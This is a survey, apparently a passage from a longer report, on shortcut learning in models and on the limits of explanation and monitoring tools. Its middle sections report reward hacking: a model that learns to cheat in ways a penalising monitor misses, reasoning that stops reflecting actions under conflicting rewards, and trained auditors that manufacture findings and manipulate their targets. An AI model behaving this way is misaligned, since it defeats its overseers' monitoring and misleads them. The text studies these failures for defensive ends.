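|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| GradCAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |

Each penalty worked best on the explanation method it targeted. After training with the gradient penalty, the network scored perfectly when measured with gradients, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the forbidden area.

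Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting take this to mean that the network still relied on the squares. Its 98.8% accuracy suggests otherwise, because the network scored exactly the same when trained without squares. LIME may be responding to the squares only because they are conspicuous, as other attribution methods did to watermarks that the networks had no reason to use. A LIME score for the network trained without squares would help test this.

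On either reading, the penalised explanation's score is no longer independent evidence. Training pushed it towards zero, so a zero may show only that training lowered the score. In principle, a network could also satisfy the gradient penalty by responding only to large changes in a square's shade. Randomising the squares, as the test set does, directly tests whether the network's predictions depend on them.

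### Two shortcuts in one photograph

Real images often contain more than one misleading cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a data set, UrbanCars, to find out what happens when developers deal with only one. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background (such as an alley or a forest road) and a second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25% of the pictures.

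One remedy they tested discards training pictures until every combination of car type and labelled cue is equally common. Like penalising an explanation, this suppresses a known shortcut, but it does so by balancing the data. The table gives accuracy on pictures like those in training, then the change in percentage points when one or both cues are misleading.

| Training | Usual pictures | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
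|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background balanced | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object balanced | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both balanced | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the background removed one gap and more than tripled the other. Balancing the object removed the second gap but widened the first. Balancing both closed the gaps but left only about 1% of the training pictures, which probably explains the low accuracy.

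Some methods try to infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes, so nobody has to label it. Which shortcut they fix can depend on when in training those mistakes are measured. For example, after one pass through the data, one network relied mostly on the background, and applying a method called EIIL at that point narrowed the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 24.7. After two passes, the network had also learned to use the object, and EIIL left gaps of 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object.

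The last row is the paper's own remedy, which edits the training pictures in several ways, such as swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate final layer on each kind of edit. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The layers are separate because a fix for one shortcut can strengthen another. On ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and networks learned to use it. Repainting images in other styles, which discourages reliance on texture, made the watermark stand out more. The ensemble of layers reduced the effect of all the shortcuts tested on ImageNet, but its designers have to know what kinds of shortcut to expect.

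### Losing a cue that happened to help

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a theory of why fixing one shortcut makes some groups worse. In a simple linear model, each cue has a strength s, equal to the log-odds that it points to the right label in training. Once training on edited images has made some shortcuts useless, the model classifies a group correctly if

s(core) + s(remaining shortcuts that point the right way) − s(remaining shortcuts that mislead) > 0.

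Suppose a car's shape indicates its type 90% of the time, which gives the shape a strength of log 9, or 2.20. A background and an object that match the type 95% of the time each have a strength of log 19, or 2.94.

| Group | Before | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 |

The model now misclassifies some pictures it used to get right, those with a misleading object, because the background had been cancelling out the object's effect. The weight on the object doesn't change in this model, so a wider gap is weak evidence that a network has come to rely more on the remaining shortcut. That can happen too, as it did with the network in Ross and colleagues' toy data.

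Alavi proves that performance on the worst group never declines as developers remove more shortcuts, and that developers can stop once the core features outweigh the remaining shortcuts. Results on UrbanCars are consistent with the first point, since balancing either cue alone still narrowed the gap for pictures in which both cues are misleading.

Tests on photographs of birds gave the predicted pattern. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing the watermark shortcut as well brought the worst group to 98.2%. With four shortcuts planted in small pictures of cats and dogs, 97.6% of the significant changes were in the predicted direction. In the same test, groups whose misleading cues had all been removed lost 8.5 points, although they were predicted not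 to change.

These tests used exact edits, which are rarely available. When a generative model edited the UrbanCars pictures, accuracy on the worst group was 72.0%, compared with 94.1% for exact edits and 20.0% for ordinary training. Errors in checking the edits can also lower accuracy. Alavi added pictures in which the edit had replaced the bird itself but kept the old label. When these made up 5% of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in the test that removed only the background shortcut.

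### Penalising what a monitor flags

For a language model, the counterpart of a forbidden pixel is a response that a monitor flags as cheating. The monitor might be a list of keywords, another language model or a probe on the activations. Penalizing flagged responses rewards the model for avoiding flags, which it can do while still cheating.

Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, while cheating always earns 1 point. If a monitor subtracts 1 point whenever it flags cheating, honest work averages 0.4, flagged cheating earns 0 and unflagged cheating still earns 1. Doubling the penalty lowers flagged cheating to −1 but leaves the other two rewards the same. If the model ever tries a kind of cheating that the monitor misses, training will reinforce it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the model's behaviour varies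 and the reward favours some of the variants.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing a program, and it also returned the test that checked the program. Their monitor caught one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. After training with a penalty, the model never did this, but it cheated in another way on about 26% of problems. Results were similar for every penalty size they tried. A developer who saw only the monitor's output would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

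### Confining cheating to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which uses the monitor to decide where the model learns from a response, and leaves the reward alone. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" set and a "forget" set.
2. Generate responses with both sets switched on, and score them with the ordinary reward.
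3. If the monitor flags a response, update only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise update both sets.
4. Alongside this, train the retain set by itself on other tasks, preferably ones that offer no opportunity to cheat, so that the model learns to work without the forget set.
5. After training, delete the forget set.

A flag doesn't reduce the model's reward, so training doesn't favor cheating that the monitor misses. On the arithmetic puzzles, the model with both sets of neurons used the detectable trick on up to 38% of problems, and the undetectable kinds did not emerge. Deleting the forget set reduced all cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When Ward and colleagues updated both sets on every response, the model solved as many problems but still cheated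 on about 22% after they deleted one set. The drop in cheating therefore depends on the routing, and not just on the extra neurons.

It is less obvious why deleting the forget set also removes cheating that the monitor misses, because unflagged responses update both sets. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, a model that already gets its reward from detectable cheating gains little by finding another kind. Second, if the forget set makes cheating in general more likely, an unflagged case is less surprising and so changes the retain set less. Third, the forget set may absorb most of the learning from such a case. The first reason fits the results on the puzzles but can't explain all the results, and the evidence for the other two is limited.

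It can't explain one result from a 32-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on roughly 30%. Without the prompt, nearly all the methods compared had cheating rates below about 5%, so GRAFT's advantage was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

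GRAFT also has drawbacks. It often does worse on the main task than a reward penalty, partly because deleting the forget set may also delete useful skills. If the model starts cheating every time during training, there is no honest work to reinforce. Other kinds of cheating can also survive if what the forget set learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to them.

The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, on single-response tasks and with monitors that had simple blind spots. The smallest model, with 135 million parameters, learned six toy tasks, and in that experiment training on the retain set also included a penalty for flagged responses. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the experiments don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

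### Rewarding the model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is also a kind of explanation, and developers may be tempted to reward it directly. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) offers a way to predict when this is safe. It splits the reward into one part that depends on the final output and another that depends on the reasoning text, and examines how the two interact.

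The reward for the output and the reward for the reasoning conflict if the second penalises reasoning that leads to a high-scoring output. Suppose a coding task rewards passing tests, the easiest way to pass is to edit them, and a penalty applies whenever the reasoning mentions editing tests. A model that edits the tests can avoid the penalty only if its reasoning doesn't reflect what it does. A reward for using British spelling in the reasoning would be orthogonal, since spelling has no bearing on the output. The two rewards are aligned if reasoning that earns the second also helps to produce a good output.

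Kaufmann and colleagues predict that conflicting rewards make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor, orthogonal rewards leave its usefulness unchanged, and aligned rewards increase it. They trained language models in environments they had classified this way beforehand. Conflicting rewards did make the reasoning less informative, although they were also hard to optimise.

In the coding example, the trouble comes from the output reward, which the model can earn by editing the tests. If the model could earn that reward only by writing working code, a penalty on reasoning about test editing would conflict with it very little.

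### Training the auditor

The investigator can also learn to game a reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and report hidden behaviours that they had planted through instructions in the target's system prompt.

They first tried two simple rewards. One scored how concerning the auditor's findings were, using ordinary production models as targets. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on the first reward ended up either pressing its targets to confess or failing outright, and the one trained on the second became aggressive and manipulative.

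Two changes helped. The first was a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. The second was to include benign targets, which have nothing planted in them. If every target in training has a flaw, an auditor can always report one without raising a false alarm. Rosu and Wang found that benign targets were necessary to keep false alarms low, and in the best version these targets made up half of the training.

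That auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its investigations mostly became controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses. It also did well on the AuditBench models, whose behaviours come from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. The realism score for its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, though realism had no separate reward.

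If the judge prefers persuasive reports to correct ones, a pairwise reward won't remove that preference, and further training could exploit it. Researchers can check for this using planted behaviours, because they know what the auditor should have found, but they lack that knowledge for a newly trained model.

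## How much does a clean explanation prove about a selected model?

When an explanation method finds nothing wrong with a newly trained model, either the model has no shortcut or the method missed it. As with a negative medical test, the probability of each depends on three numbers: the share of models that use a shortcut, the method's hit rate (the share of those models that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of the other models that it flags). The miss rate is 1 minus the hit rate.

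In an invented example, a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 20 use a shortcut. The tool catches 40% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a shortcut | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No shortcut | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Of the 84 models with a clean result, 12 use a shortcut, so a clean result lowers the probability only from 20% to about 14%. An alarm raises it to 50%, because half of the 16 flagged models are innocent. In terms of odds, a clean result multiplies the odds of a shortcut by

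(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

Here that is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which changes the odds from 1 to 4 into 1 to 6. The next table shows other tools, with the same starting probability of 20%.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 40% | 1% | 13% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |
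| 90% | 1% | 2% | 96% |

A tool that flags models with shortcuts and models without them equally often provides no information about which kind a model is. Reducing false alarms makes a flag much more convincing but hardly changes how much a clean result proves, which depends mostly on how often the tool misses shortcuts.

The starting probability that a model uses the shortcut also matters, and choosing the model by its aggregate score can raise it. If the shortcut improves the score, it will be more common among selected models than among the candidates. Suppose half of the selected models use it. After a clean result from the 40% tool, the probability that a selected model uses the shortcut is still 40%. Selection doesn't raise the starting probability if models without the shortcut score just as well, as happened with the copies of BERT.

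Developers rarely know any of these numbers for their own model. AuditBench showed that hit rates on planted flaws vary with how the researchers planted them. Training a model against the explanation tool can raise the miss rate without removing the shortcut.

### Why repeating a test adds little

If the tool's errors were independent from one run to the next, five clean results would lower the probability that the model uses a shortcut from 20% to 3%. But a tool that misses a shortcut once will often miss it again for the same reason.

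Suppose half of the shortcuts use visible cues such as a hospital tag, which the tool catches 70% of the time. The other half use cues such as a slight blur, and the tool flags those models only 10% of the time, the same rate as for models with no shortcut. The average hit rate is still 40%, and one clean result still leaves a 14% probability of a shortcut. Five clean results lower that probability only to 11%, and more runs can't lower it further. Repeated runs can rule out the 10 models with visible cues, but they leave 10 with hidden cues for every 80 with no shortcut. If the tool computes the same heat map from the same images each time, even the second run adds no information.

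A different kind of test can add more evidence. Suppose the tool raises an alarm about a cue, and the developer adds that cue to clean inputs to see whether the predictions change. Say this second test has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its errors are unrelated to the tool's. If the predictions change, the probability of a shortcut rises from 50% to 94%, and if they don't, it falls to 17%. The developer can't run this test after a clean result, because there is no suspected cue to add.

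### What feature attribution cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats explanations as diagnostic tests. A user has one input and an attribution value for one of its features, and must decide from that value alone whether changing the feature within some range would change the model's output.

The paper's main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on a baseline, such as the training data or a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

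For any such method, and any rule for interpreting its values, the theorem states that

lowest hit rate ≤ highest false-alarm rate.

The lowest hit rate is for the responsive model least likely to be flagged, and the highest false-alarm rate is for the unresponsive model most likely to be flagged. Always flagging, never flagging or tossing a coin would make the two sides of the same inequality equal, so the method isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing.

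Suppose two networks each take a single pixel as input. The pixel's brightness is 0.8, and the baseline is black (0). The first network outputs 0.7 at every brightness. The second also outputs 0.7 at 0.8 and at 0, but drops to 0.2 if the brightness changes slightly from 0.8. Completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 in both networks, so nobody could tell from it which one responds to small changes. A third network might be flat around 0.8 but output 0.1 for black. The pixel would then get an attribution of 0.6, although small changes to it have no effect.

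The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the set of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

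These assumptions exclude several cases. Most attribution methods correctly describe a linear model. For small enough changes, the gradient is reliable, though SHAP and integrated gradients may not be. The theorem also doesn't apply when the baseline lies within the range of interest, as it does when the baseline is a blank corner and the question is what happens when the corner goes blank. Finally, the result concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on the networks that training produces.

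Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range, recorded how much the output varied, and checked whether attributions could identify the features with large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. However, each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and a heat map that is unreliable for single pixels might still highlight a whole tag.

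*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attributions to separate features can't represent even very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but attributions to groups of features can. This supports asking about a tag as a whole when it consists of many pixels that always appear together.

As an alternative to attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues propose asking the model directly. A user can change the feature at random n times and flag the model if the output ever moves by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the changes cover a range δ, the hit rate is

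1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five queries give a hit rate of 92% for one feature. For ten features changed together, a hit rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An inspector who already suspects a tag avoids most of these queries by comparing images with and without it.

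### Rudin's case for readable models

A developer could also avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, which has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so that its own calculation is the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models wherever a decision seriously affects someone's life, instead of black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for people to follow or that their owners keep secret.

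Rudin uses "explanation" mainly for a second model that imitates the original, and argues that such a copy must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. A copy that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user can't tell which cases those are. When something goes wrong, developers have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

A copy can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A copy could therefore use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that has no access to race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have been misled in this way when it built a linear copy of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in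 American courts, and concluded from the copy that COMPAS depended on race.

Critics of heat maps say they show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses that part. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same.

Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often no less accurate than others on structured data with meaningful features. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project on New York's power grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results let the team find errors in the data and significantly improve the predictions.

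This argument is strong for a hospital or court that works with tables of records. Anyone who reads the list can see a rule that uses the hospital's name, though someone still has to recognise it as a shortcut. There is less evidence that the argument holds for images and text. Rudin says some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy, but the examples of equal accuracy above come from structured data.

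Concept bottleneck models are one attempt to extend the idea to images. They predict concepts chosen by experts, then base the answer on those concepts. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an example in which experts improved a model's assessments of knee X-rays by correcting its concepts, but note that someone has to choose the concepts and that these don't transfer easily to other tasks or even other data sets. Similarly, the reward model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues built from sparse autoencoder features has exact arithmetic, but the names of its features can mislead.

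Another answer to Rudin is that an explanation needn't imitate the whole model. A developer may only want to know whether a classifier depends on a tag, which activation patching and edited inputs test directly. A heat map that is often wrong can still suggest what to test, though it would be a poor basis for telling a prisoner why a court had refused parole.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

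Lee and colleagues take a more hopeful view. They argue that interpretation could distinguish a sound model from an equally high-scoring one that relies on a shortcut, if its claims met three standards:

- Falsifiable: an experiment could prove the claim wrong.
- Reproducible: the claim holds across repeated runs and on new kinds of input.
- Predictive: the claim implies how the model will behave in cases nobody has tried.

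Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a male doctor. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron could represent the profession, which would suggest bias, or simply the person's gender. Both readings fit the training data, but testing sentences that identify a teacher as a man can refute one of them, because the neuron should be active on those sentences only if it represents gender.

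Lee and colleagues admit that current methods fall short. By their ratings, sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models and probes each fail at least one of the three standards, and attention maps fail all three. For sparse autoencoders, they cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

In another case, a shortcut was available but models did not always use it. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In popular data sets, the hypothesis alone often gives the answer away. The language model RoBERTa was right 70% of the time on one of them without seeing the premise, compared with 91% when it saw both sentences. The 70% result does not show that the model ignored the premise when it saw both.

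Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing 600 examples. They chose examples that a simpler model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from counts of words and short phrases. In 300 of them, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, they kept the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" and moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would still give its original answer, which would now be wrong.

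The full model was right on 73% of these 300 edited examples. It did worst, at 42%, where the edit changed the answer from "leaves it open" to "supports". On the other 300, from a related task, it was right about 75% of the time. The model clearly used the premise. It may also have relied partly on the shortcut, which could help explain the drop from 91%, but the edited examples may have been harder too. Srikanth and Rudinger call a model that succeeds when given only part of the input an "agnostic warning sign", because it shows that a full model could be taking the shortcut but not that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later found that full models may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

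In the diagnostic calculation, a shortcut in the training data should therefore raise the starting probability, but not to 100%. Lee and colleagues argue from this case that evaluation alone often can't determine what a model understands. But the best evidence here came from changing the inputs and reading the answers, without looking inside the model. The case supports testing specific claims about mechanisms more than it supports any particular interpretability tool.

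### How Anthropic's team judged its tools

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), team member Jack Lindsey announced a shift towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving more practical. Anthropic was already running monitors based on tools that do this, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

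Lindsey also explains why the tools are needed sooner. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents that include cyber exploits directed at real people and systems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's team, had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

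This judgement fits the arithmetic. A primary line of defence needs a low miss rate, because people have to trust it when it finds nothing. An investigation starts from behaviour already observed, so even an error-prone tool can help by suggesting a cause for other methods to check. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6, they used varied prompts and other interpretability methods to check hypotheses drawn from descriptions of its activations.

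### Checking one model step by step

In this invented example, a developer trains a language model on maths problems with the plain sum of three rewards, for correctness, format and brevity, and selects it for its high average over the three. The developer also has a comparison model trained on correctness alone. The checks are ordered roughly from least to most work.

1. **Inspect the separate scores.** The selected model solves 62% of the problems and the comparison model solves 70%. Responses that are wrong but short and well formatted make up 30% of the selected model's output and 8% of the comparison model's. This refutes the idea that the high average came from better maths. If the two models had been equally accurate and had made similar mistakes, the scores would have refuted the suspicion that the extra rewards cost accuracy on these problems. They could not have ruled out a shortcut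 that happens to give right answers on them.

2. **Form a hypothesis.** Most of the short wrong answers are to problems with long statements, and descriptions of the model's activations often mention a lengthy question. The developer's hypothesis is that a long statement makes the model guess. A rival hypothesis is that difficulty makes it guess, since long problems tend to be harder. Existing responses may already refute the length hypothesis, if the model guesses just as often on short problems of equal difficulty. Suppose they don't. The developer writes down what each hypothesis predicts before running the next test.

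3. **Edit the inputs.** The developer adds irrelevant sentences to 200 short, easy problems without changing their answers. The length hypothesis predicts more guessing, and the difficulty hypothesis predicts little change. Guesses rise from 5% to 35% in the selected model and from 4% to 6% in the comparison model, so the extra text does not simply confuse any model. This refutes difficulty as the whole explanation. No rise would have refuted the length hypothesis for problems of this kind.

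4. **Intervene inside the model.** The developer runs the short and padded versions of each problem. At the last token of the padded prompt, the developer replaces the activations in one middle layer with those from the short version. As a control, the replacement comes from the same problem with different padding. If guessing stays at 35%, that refutes the claim that this place alone controls the behaviour, but the result of the input test still stands. If guessing falls to 5% in both conditions, the disruption itself may be responsible. A fall only with the short version's activations shows that something at this place affects guessing, but not that it represents length, since the replacement carries over everything else that differs between the two runs.

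5. **Retrain without the suspect reward.** The developer trains several new models with all three rewards and several without brevity, using the same set of random seeds for both groups, and gives them all the padded problems. If the models without the brevity reward guess just as often, that refutes the claim that this reward is needed to produce the habit. If only the models with all three rewards have the habit, brevity is needed in this training set-up, but it may not be enough by itself. A guess can earn the format reward too, so a third group trained without that reward would show whether the habit needs both. These are all new models, so the evidence that the selected model itself responds to length still comes from the edited problems.
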